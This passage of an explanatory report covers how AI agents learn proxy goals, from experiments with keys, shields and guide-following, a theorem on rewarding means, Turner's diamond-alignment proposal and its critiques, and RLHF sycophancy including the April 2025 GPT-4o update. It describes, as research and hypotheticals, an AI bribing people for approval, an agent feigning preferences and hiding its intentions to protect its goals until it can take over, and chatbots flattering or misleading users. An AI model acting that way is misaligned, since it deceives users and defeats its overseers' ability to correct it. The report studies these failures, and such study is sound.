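Collecting extra keys delays the reward but doesn't reduce the total if the agent still reaches the last chest. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. If that number is 0.99, a 50-step detour reduces the value of opening a chest by about 40%. Occasionally the agent did get less total reward, because it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory and left chests unopened.

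The agent's pursuit of keys it already had suggests that its goal depended more on the appearance of keys than on having them. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase those, but one that headed for anything that looked like a key might well do so, especially as this agent had no memory and chose its moves from the current screen. Similarly, an agent might pursue whatever its smile detector classes as a smile.

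Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because keys were more frequent targets than chest openings, and because chests were so plentiful in training that it could concentrate on finding keys. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. Treating a means as an end can therefore help an agent learn, as long as the means stays useful.

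Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with shields. Their agent moved around a grid that began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earned 1 point for each apple and nothing for collecting a shield, and it lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster.

Some agents were trained in episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always present in episodes that short, so concentrating on shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

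Pursued alone, both proxies are perverse in the sense defined earlier, because an agent could collect every key without opening a chest or every shield without eating an apple. But the agents trained in 25-step episodes still collected apples, and the key-collecting agent still opened chests.

### Following a guide into penalties

A teacher can also be a means to reward. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained an agent to learn by watching another player. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres, and has to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it does not know. It may start at any sphere and go round in either direction, so with five spheres, a random guess at the whole order is right one time in 12.

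The first sphere always earns 1. Each later sphere earns 1 if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong, but the agent earns nothing for re-entering the sphere it has just left. During training, an expert bot often led the agent through the spheres in the right order. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits to spheres, not on staying near the bot. However, the team trained the network to predict where the bot was, which encouraged it to pay attention to the bot. The trained agent typically visited the spheres in the right order on its first try.

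Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and the agent followed it. Under the game's rules, an agent that follows an expert to ten spheres earns 10. One that follows an anti-expert to ten spheres earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually earns 0 or 1.

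The agent kept following the anti-expert even though its observations included the rewards and penalties it had just received. This makes the experiment a better test of reward-seeking than CoinRun, where the agent could not observe its reward. A capable reward-seeker would have stopped following the anti-expert after a few penalties and tried other spheres.

The test is still imperfect, because the agent may not have known how to use the penalties. The expert never led it to a wrong sphere in training, so it had little chance to learn that a penalty could mean the guide was unreliable. Shah and colleagues list crossing the landscape and imitating another player as the agent's capabilities, but they do not show that it could also work out the order from penalties. Some of the failure may therefore be due to incompetence rather than a wrong goal. But the agent would have earned more reward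 by standing still, which takes no skill, than by following the anti-expert.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, but it lost much less reward than when it competently followed a bad guide.

The team that built this agent wanted it to learn from others and was not trying to produce a wrong goal. The result is therefore somewhat better evidence than the keys-and-chests experiment that such goals arise by accident, since the researchers in that experiment planned the change. It is weak evidence about how often they arise, because Shah and colleagues still had to introduce a guide that was always wrong. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns whom to copy, a remedy similar to moving the coin in CoinRun.

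### How a guide resembles a sign of approval

A guide's behaviour is somewhat like an approval cue, an observable sign that a person or grader is pleased, such as a smile or a passed test. The agent couldn't see the correct order of the spheres, but it could easily see the bot's position, and following the bot nearly always earned reward. Signs of approval are similarly easier to recognise than good work. An agent that learns to rely on a guide or on signs of approval can do well throughout training and keep relying on them after they become misleading.

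Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that makes this mistake with a sign of approval. Its developers train it to write computer code, using programmers' judgments of which of two pieces of work is better. It comes to want people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its changes into a project. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the AI learns more about the world, it finds that it can break into other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

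The sphere-visiting agent has no comparable reason to interfere with its guide. The bot chooses its route regardless of what the agent does, so even a capable agent's best way to follow it might be simply to follow. People give clicks and smiles in response to the agent's work, so an agent that wants more of them has a reason to influence those people, and a capable agent's best way to obtain smiles might be to drug them.

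Following the guide also earned no reward in itself. When the guide went wrong, the agent received accurate penalties, and further training on them could have corrected the agent. A chatbot that flatters its users, however, may be rewarded for the flattery itself, because developers often use people's approval to calculate the reward. More training of the same kind would then make the problem worse.

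Following a guide is a perverse goal, since an agent can follow perfectly without ever visiting two spheres in the right order. The harm this goal does depends on the guide. Trainers who control the guide can make the agent useful again by replacing it, but someone else could also replace the guide to misuse the agent.

### When the reward function pays for the means

In the experiments with keys, shields and spheres, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The mistake can also be in the reward function, when it rewards an agent for a step that is useful only because of where it leads. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that even a small reward of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour, rather than just encouraging the agent to do the task as a person would.

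Their example has three states, described here as a waiting room, a ladder and a treasure. At each step the agent can stay or try to move on. From the waiting room, it reaches the ladder with a small probability ε each time it tries. Moving on from the ladder always takes it to the treasure, and after one step there it always returns to the waiting room. The true reward per step is 0 in the waiting room, −1 on the ladder and a large number *M* at the treasure.

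Suppose that *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the waiting room, one on the ladder and one at the treasure. It earns 99 every 102 steps:

average true reward = (100 − 1) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.97 per step

An agent that climbs onto the ladder and stays there earns −1 per step, and no policy can do worse.

Now suppose the trainers give the ladder a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the treasure, and the rest of their reward function is correct. Under this faulty reward function, always moving on earns (100 + 1) ÷ 102, or about 0.99 per step, while staying on the ladder earns 1 per step. Staying on the ladder is therefore the best policy under the faulty reward function, although it is the worst under the true one and the trainers gave the ladder only a hundredth of the treasure's reward.

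Marklund and colleagues also define the mistake more generally. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible, compared with its long-run average. In this example, the ladder's value is about 97 higher than the waiting room's, because an agent on the ladder has finished its long wait. The treasure's value is about 99 higher. A reward function confuses reward with value to a degree β if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

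faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

If β is 3%, the ladder receives about 1.9 and the best policy is to stay there. By the formulas in the extended version of the paper (2025), any β above about 2% makes staying the best policy in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β above zero, the worst policy earns more of the faulty reward than any other policy once the treasure is large enough and the wait long enough.

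The example depends on two conditions:

- The agent cannot often visit the state with the high reward.
- It can often visit a state that has a high value but a true reward well below average.

Changing the numbers shows why the first condition matters. If an attempt to leave the waiting room succeeded half the time, a full round would take an average of four steps. Staying on the ladder would be the better policy only if its reward were more than 33, so a reward of 1 would do no harm. The second condition fails if the agent has to leave the ladder after one step, because it then has to wait before every visit, and a small reward there can't keep it from the treasure.

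Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in many more complicated environments with these two properties, but they have proved it only for the three-state example. They also think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict to fit real reward functions exactly.

### How people's choices can cause the mistake

A reward function learned from human feedback can also be faulty. Trainers often show people pairs of short clips of an agent, ask which clip is better, and train a reward model on the answers. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward the agent earns in each clip. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure in the corner of a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, it earns nothing in both, so the method assumes that people have no preference. But they would probably choose the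 clip in which the robot gets closer to the treasure, and the reward model would then learn to reward getting closer.

Marklund and colleagues analyse an extreme version in which each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state, and people judge the clips by the reward they expect to follow as well as the reward they see. They prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1, its maximum. With ε at 0.01, staying on the ladder is then the best policy for the learned reward as long as the treasure is worth just over 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

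In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play old Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed the ladder, and that the agent stayed at the top indefinitely. The game fits their two conditions because the agent can finish the level only once but can stay on the ladder for any length of time.

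Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI trained on choices between session transcripts might learn a reward for each short period of resistance. A cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward, so the AI could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Its developers would presumably notice and correct this, but the researchers worry that the AI might then pursue another intermediate step, which would need another correction.

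One possible remedy is to assume instead that people's choices depend on both the reward in a clip and the value of the state where it ends. Van Roy describes a method he and Marklund proposed in 2024 that does this. It estimates the two separately, so trainers can reward the agent only for the first.

### Two mistakes with similar results

The agent at the top of the ladder and the agent with too many keys both pursue a means after it has stopped being useful. Researchers can tell the two problems apart by measuring the training reward in the new situation. An agent that stays on the ladder scores highly on the reward function its trainers gave it, while an agent that follows a bad guide scores very poorly. More varied training might correct the agent that follows the guide, but it could make the ladder agent stay on ladders more reliably.

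Marklund and colleagues' theorem compares how much reward different policies earn, whatever leads an agent to follow them, so it holds even if the agent does not want reward. The kind of agent Turner describes can therefore learn to stay on the ladder too. It only has to try staying there during training, which is easy.

The same arithmetic might also apply to an agent trained on a correct reward. Suppose an agent came to assign a value of 100 to being at the treasure and 1 to being on the ladder, and chose its plans by their average value per step. It would stay on the ladder for the same reason. An agent with a loose collection of habits might climb the ladder and carry on. The risk therefore depends partly on whether agents form the kind of unified goal that Turner and Wentworth disagreed about.

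The key-collecting agent usually avoided an extreme result, partly because a maze contains a limited number of keys. Once it had collected them all, it could go on to the remaining chests. But it sometimes chased the keys in its inventory, which it could never pick up, so it could keep trying until the episode ended.

### A key that opens nothing

Language models can also repeat a useful step when it is not needed. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The experiment involved no reward and did not change the model's weights. Gopher had learned from the samples to ask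 at least one question first.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a useless key would distract GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received a text map of a small maze and chose one move. It was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it could see the whole maze, so it had no need to explore.

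In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. Others had a key but no door. A third set had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared these mazes with otherwise identical ones without the key. They ran the model about 100 times in each setting.

| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
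|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

Without a door, the model made few wrong moves, but 75% of them took it closer to the key. This is only suggestive, because a wrong move often takes the model closer to the key by chance, depending on where the key is. The gap between 71.4% and 75.5% could easily be chance too, since it is about four runs in a hundred. The model's preference for the path with the key is stronger evidence, because with no preference it would have picked up the key in about half of the runs.

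The key seems to have had a specific effect beyond that of an unfamiliar layout. In separate tests, Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant change in performance. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

Several details make a familiar association more likely than a stable goal of getting keys. The model ignored the key in 83% of runs when there was no door, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent routinely collected every key. Unlike that agent, the model had not been through thousands of mazes in which keys led to reward, though its earlier training probably included many descriptions of games in which they did. It was also much more likely to pick up a key when doing so added no steps. Perhaps the model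 preferred a path with a key when two paths were otherwise equally good, but would not have gone far to get one.

However, a weak but stable preference for keys could produce the same pattern by affecting the model's choice only when the key took very few or no extra steps to reach. The pattern could also come from the instructions, which described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before it could open a door. A model that applied this advice too broadly might fetch a key in a maze without a door, just as Gopher asked about a number it already had. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the advice, replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that works the same way, and varying the number of extra steps needed to reach it.

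## A proposal to make an agent value diamonds and not shiny objects

Researchers can vary an agent's surroundings to find out which goal it has learned, and trainers could vary them early in training to influence which goal it learns. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) builds a detailed proposal on that second use. It describes how simple rewards might produce an AI that makes large numbers of diamonds, rather than one that makes something that accompanied diamonds in training.

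Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. A simple target lets researchers ask whether they can give an AI a chosen goal at all, without having to work out what a good future would contain. The story therefore counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, provided it then makes real diamonds. Turner was not trying to produce an AI that cares only about diamonds. He says he made up many of the details and expects a lot of them to be wrong. He also thought that powerful AI was more likely to come from language models than from the kind of training he describes.

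### The training story

The AI starts as a large network that learns to predict images, text and other data, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people. The data contain more about diamonds than usual, including recordings of people walking up to diamonds because they want them. Turner assumes that the network will form a concept of diamonds close to the human one before it receives any reward. He relies partly on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world will form many of the same concepts.

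The trainers then use a policy-gradient method to reward the robot for approaching a diamond it can see. The network already has a concept of diamonds and can walk up to things, so Turner expects the easiest change to be one that connects the two, so that the robot goes to a diamond when there is one. But a robot that goes to gems, to shiny objects or to objects in general would earn the same reward.

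To rule these out, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a small object or something white and shiny, and penalise the robot for approaching. Suppose a robot learns by the same arithmetic as the litter robot, with one weight for diamonds and one for shininess, both starting at zero. Two rewarded approaches to a diamond raise both weights to about 0.77, and the robot would now approach polished glass 68% of the time. The trainers then show it glass and give a reward of −1 for each approach. Each approach lowers the shininess weight but does not change the diamond weight, because no diamond is present. After three approaches the shininess weight is about −0.42, and the robot goes to glass 40% of the time. It also goes to diamonds less often, 59% of the time instead of 82%, so the trainers have to keep alternating between the two kinds of training.

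Turner suggests that trainers could look inside the network and choose scenes in which only its diamond feature predicts the reward. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, proposed putting a label that reads "diamond" under the diamonds to activate the concept more strongly. Training would then also need scenes with labelled sapphires and unlabelled diamonds, for example, or the robot might learn to approach labels.

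Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these lessons at the very start of reinforcement learning. At that point the robot reacts to what it sees and knows nothing about its training, so it can't pretend to prefer diamonds, as an agent might if it wanted shiny things and knew its trainers would try to change that. This step assumes the trainers can finish before the robot understands its situation, which may be difficult if it has already read a lot about how people train AI.

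The trainers then make the tasks harder, moving from simple to difficult mazes and from easy to hard chess, and each task ends beside a diamond. Since diamonds are present at every reward, Turner expects the agent's drive towards them to grow more than its other drives. The trainers also offer gambles, penalising the agent for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average, so that it comes to care about the number of diamonds. Turner admits that this may also make it care more about reward. He assumes that the agent keeps using its original concept of a diamond while it learns more advanced ones.

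Turner thinks the agent would eventually learn how training changes it while predicting its own future. For example, a person who doesn't know that seeing pretzels makes them want some will wrongly predict that they'll walk past the bag. An agent that mainly wants diamonds would then protect that goal, much as Turner's trash-collecting AI would. It might test each update on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its goals had changed. In Turner's story, it also hides its intentions until it can take over the world.

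This last step assumes that the agent already values diamonds above all else and understands itself well enough to keep that value. Turner doubts that knowledge alone would be enough, since he sometimes opens a web page after telling himself that it will change his habits for the worse. The step would work just as well for an agent that wanted shiny objects, so the early lessons have to succeed in teaching the agent to value diamonds.

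### Mistakes in the rewards

Wentworth thought most of the individual steps were basically right, but he saw a fatal flaw in the labels, because trainers make mistakes when deciding which approaches to reward. If the agent can represent whatever actually determines the reward, a drive to satisfy that will match the reward even where the drive towards diamonds does not, so training will strengthen it more than the drive towards diamonds.

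Pope replied that the true source of a reward is very hard to infer. People had to learn about the brain's reward circuits from neuroscience, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote their lives to activating their own. Pope also thinks that networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning a more complicated rule that explains them. Wentworth partly accepted this, but said that an agent can exploit its trainers without fully understanding them if it learns a simple pattern in their mistakes. One such pattern let the simulated claw earn reward by hovering in front of the ball.

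Turner's examples of mistakes were fairly harmless. In one, the trainers reward 99% of approaches to cut stones and only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. Wentworth pointed out that this only withholds reward from good behaviour, and that rewarding bad behaviour is more dangerous. For example, a trainer might reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake. The agent may well have a concept that covers both diamonds and good imitations, since people use both in jewellery, and trainers can penalise only the fakes they recognise.

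The damage from a few such mistakes depends on how training strengthens competing drives. Suppose the trainers show 500 diamonds and 500 other objects, and ten of the other objects are fakes that the trainers mistake for diamonds. An agent that goes to diamonds earns 500 rewards, and one that goes to whatever looks like a diamond earns 510. If a drive's strength is proportional to the reward it has earned, the wrong drive ends up 2% stronger. Wentworth expected strength to grow exponentially with the number of bits of information that a drive gets right. If each fake counts as one bit and doubles the wrong drive's relative strength, ten fakes make it about 1,000 (2^10) times stronger than the right one.

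Turner expected a smoother relationship, in which more mistakes somewhat weaken the drive towards diamonds. Neither tested his rule. Wentworth later said that his argument did not depend on exponential growth, since long training on varied data might also eliminate every drive that fits the reward imperfectly. Turner became a little more worried about mistakes.

Another commenter described two possible orders of events. In one, the agent learns to exploit the trainers' mistakes, and the drive to do so gradually replaces its drive towards diamonds. In the other, the agent starts protecting its goal before it notices the mistakes, so it doesn't exploit them. Wentworth agreed that the second order was possible, but he thought that controlling one's own training was a very advanced skill and that the agent would discover the mistakes sooner. The commenter answered that, to control its training,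 the agent would mostly just have to keep pursuing diamonds.

Pope expected the agent to have both drives and many others based on slightly different ideas of a diamond. It might prefer polished stones to a giant slab of pure diamond, for example, because its trainers think of diamonds as jewellery. Wentworth thought a mixture would provide little safety, because conditions that make one proxy fail will probably make similar ones fail too, and a group of related drives could control most decisions. Turner thinks that the more drives influence the agent's decisions, the more likely it is that some of them push it towards what the trainers wanted. He would much rather be certain that 10% of the universe's reachable resources will go to his values than have a 20% chance that all of them will. On that view, an agent that makes both diamonds and imitations is a reasonable success.

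Wentworth also noticed that nothing in the training rewards the agent for making diamonds, so it might only want to be near them, not to create more. He suggested an easy change, which was to reward the agent for increasing the amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner accepted that trainers could add this reward but expected the agent to start making diamonds anyway.

### Whether the agent would exploit the test

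Wentworth recommended a standard check on any training plan, which is to assume that the agent will pursue whatever generates its reward and see whether the result is acceptable. He complained that Turner had rejected the useful part of this check along with the part Turner disagreed with. Another commenter similarly argued that critics could still look for errors in the proposed rewards and describe a policy that exploits them.

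Turner answered, as in his essay on reward, that training strengthens only what the agent has tried, so an error matters only if the agent comes across it. His trainers therefore have to give good rewards in the situations that arise, until the agent can manage its own training. They do not need a rule that correctly scores every plan a superintelligence could imagine. That is much easier, but a capable agent creates many of the situations it meets, and some may contain errors that nobody foresaw.

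The agent might also exploit its own concept of a diamond. A learned concept could have faults like those that let meaningless dots fool image models. Turner imagines a diamond concept that responds very strongly to plans for growing diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on a particular Tuesday. He thinks an agent that understood itself would not search for such plans. He compares this with his own desire to spend time with friends. He could search for a plan that would trick him into rating it highly as time with friends, but he doesn't want to, because he predicts that he would end up daydreaming alone.

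One commenter asked how this search differs from thinking very hard about what to do, since anyone who considers enough plans will find some appealing for bad reasons. Turner was confident that they differ, but he had no general rule for which plans an agent would decline to examine. His answer works best against deliberate self-deception, but an agent could also come across the bacteria while sincerely looking for good plans, and judge them by the only concept of diamonds it has. Turner thinks this might happen to a small extent.

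### What lasts as the agent learns

The same commenter worried that stranger but more effective concepts would gradually replace the agent's idea of a diamond. Turner expected the original concept to survive because it keeps guiding the choices that earn reward, though he agreed it might not. He also left open what would happen to goals that refer to the agent itself. An agent that believes it is a robot can want to be near diamonds, but it is unclear what "near" would mean to it once it learned it was a program running on a server farm.

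Another reader doubted that early training has much lasting effect on very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, so training might strengthen all the useful drives together, whereas Turner's account depends on the first drive growing at the expense of the others. Brown and Young's agents did keep many of their early preferences, but they were small networks in simple mazes.

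Soares criticised the later steps in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds doesn't teach it to think, and that once the tasks require thought, the rewards will also strengthen drives to understand the world or use memory efficiently. When the agent reflects on its conflicting drives, it might settle on one of these, even if another drive is stronger at first. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and side with the unease after some thought.

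Turner agreed that the agent would have other drives, and his own story includes drives towards power and games, and weak ones towards human approval and reward. But he argued that an agent that makes most of its choices by their effect on diamonds would reject any way of settling conflicts between its drives that led to no diamonds. He thinks reflection removes a drive that directly opposes stronger ones, as a drive to mock people opposes a drive to be kind. Diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so an agent that wants both could make diamonds from one kind of comet and staples from another.

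A participant in that discussion thought that drives towards science or power would have an advantage over the drive towards diamonds, because they would be more closely tied to the planning an agent uses to reflect. The drive towards diamonds might be more like an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would count among their deepest values. An agent might plan around such an urge.

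The participants also discussed the comparison with evolution, and one asked whether people stop having children as they become more intelligent and powerful. Another pointed out that people with more education and income do have fewer children, often because they put other desires first. The first reply was that hardly anyone in rich countries gives up children altogether for education. A goal that weakens without disappearing would satisfy Turner but not Soares, whose version of the problem requires an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing.

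### The same method with smiles

One reader thought the story didn't depend on the physical properties of diamonds, and asked why trainers couldn't replace "approach diamond" with "satisfy humans". Turner did not expect that version to go well as written. He would want the AI to have a range of values, and he thought satisfying people would probably be a bad choice for its only value concerning people.

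Trainers could still use contrasts to discourage particular proxies. The table is an illustration and not part of Turner's proposal. It assumes that the trainers want an agent to make people happy and that pretraining has given the agent concepts of both happiness and smiles.

| What the trainers show | What they reward | The proxy this discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a smiling face | Ignoring the photograph | Smile-like shapes |
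| A bored person in a smiling mask | Trying to cheer the person up | Smile-like shapes on living people |
| An unhappy person whom a photographer has told to smile | Trying to cheer the person up | Real facial expressions |
| A happy person whose face is hidden | Carrying on with whatever pleased the person | Smiles that the agent can see |
| A patient laughing because of laughing gas | Leaving the gas alone and telling a joke | Laughter from any cause |

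The trainers can label most of these scenes correctly because they arranged them. But a polite laugh at a bad joke might fool them, as a good imitation diamond would, and there is no test for happiness as reliable as a jeweller's test for diamonds.

Other contrasts require technology that nobody has yet. Except in a convincing simulation, the trainers cannot show the agent a drug that keeps people delighted for life, artificial people who enjoy everything, or a way to change what people want until they are easy to please. Laughing gas is a weak version of the drug, but an agent that learns not to use it might learn that people should have a reason to be amused, or only that it should avoid laughing gas.

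Timing is another difficulty. Turner wants the agent to see the contrasts early, while it is too naive to pretend, but the most harmful ways of producing smiles become available only once it is very capable. The early training would therefore have to teach it a concept that excludes methods it has never encountered.

### What would have to be true

For the diamond proposal to work, the network must already have a concept close to the intended one when the rewards begin. The trainers must separate that concept from competing ones while the agent still responds without pretending, and their mistakes must not form a pattern that is easier to learn than the concept itself. The drive they create must stay strong as the tasks get harder and as the agent reflects on its own values, and the concept must keep roughly the same meaning as the agent learns more.

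Turner thought that researchers could study the early conditions in existing systems by looking inside networks as their goals form. The maze study he later joined comes closest to testing this, though it examined a network after training. The trainers had not penalised the mouse for going to an empty corner, so the study does not show whether contrasts would have stopped the mouse from being drawn there. The experiments with relocated coins and cheese give better evidence that varied training can weaken a proxy that people have already guessed.

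There seems to be no published test of the full story, which requires an agent that understands its own training. In the discussion of *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, one participant suggested training a million AIs with different reward schemes, measuring how close each came to valuing diamonds, and using the results to design the next batch. The participant also noted that the agents that seemed best might only be better at lying. To rule that out, researchers would need a reliable way to read an agent's goals from its network.

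## Chatbots trained on what people approve of

Turner's smile-trained agent is imaginary, but developers train chatbots in a similar way. People choose which of a chatbot's responses they prefer, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes the approved kind of response more common. A thumbs-up is an approval cue like a smile, and it usually but not always means that the chatbot helped. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

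The best-known side effect is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the usual five-seven-five syllable pattern, and the chatbot calls it lovely without mentioning the syllables.

### How ratings turn into flattery

The usual training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of its responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices:

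probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, A's score should be about 0.41 higher. The developers then use a policy-gradient method such as PPO to train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal version of this last step, in which

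new chance of a response ∝ original chance × e^(β × score)

and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. As an illustration, suppose a user says something false. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that all agreeing responses get the same score, and so do all corrections. With β at 1, the trained chatbot agrees 27% of the time. With β at 5 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β at 10, 94%. A mild preference among raters can become a very strong tendency in the chatbot.

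Training can also make the model agree with the falsehood less often. If raters prefer the correction in 55% of comparisons, a β of 5 reduces agreement from 20% to 8%. The result also depends on how often the original model agrees. If it agrees only once in a thousand times, agreement stays below 1% even when raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons and β is 5.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters also favor confident answers, because checking an answer takes time and knowledge and people rely on shortcuts instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering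 or long.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

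Most prompts were therefore in the second group. Human choices also favour agreement less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons between responses. They scored each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and checked whether people preferred the more validating one.

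| Collection | Preferred response more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more validating response about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% of the time in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had the facts right. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the more validating response won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

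Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not simply like flattery. But the arithmetic above shows that even a preference of around 59% could have a large effect if it also held for false claims and training optimized strongly for it. Rewarding appropriate agreement can also cause trouble. When users are mostly right, a chatbot that agrees with them earns nearly the same reward as one that checks their claims, so "agree with the user" is a proxy goal in this report's sense. Agreeing differs from honest help when the user is wrong, and in those conversations the raters may be wrong too.

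Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades responses against written criteria, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead such a grader to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. The team had selected values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

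### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

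OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' clicks probably amplified the shift. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it cannot isolate the effect of the clicks.

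Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so a trial that measured their approval was likely to miss any sycophancy that this training had caused.

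By Sunday 27 April, after watching early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that OpenAI's documentation for its next major model, GPT-5, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

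Pure agreement is a perverse goal because a chatbot can agree with everything without helping anyone. The updated GPT-4o was less extreme, since it still answered questions and other reward signals still affected its training. But it could do more harm than anything in the game experiments, because people were asking it for personal advice and some may have acted on it. The fault was easy to correct because the model did nothing to prevent its replacement and OpenAI still had the earlier version.

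### Convincing the people who check

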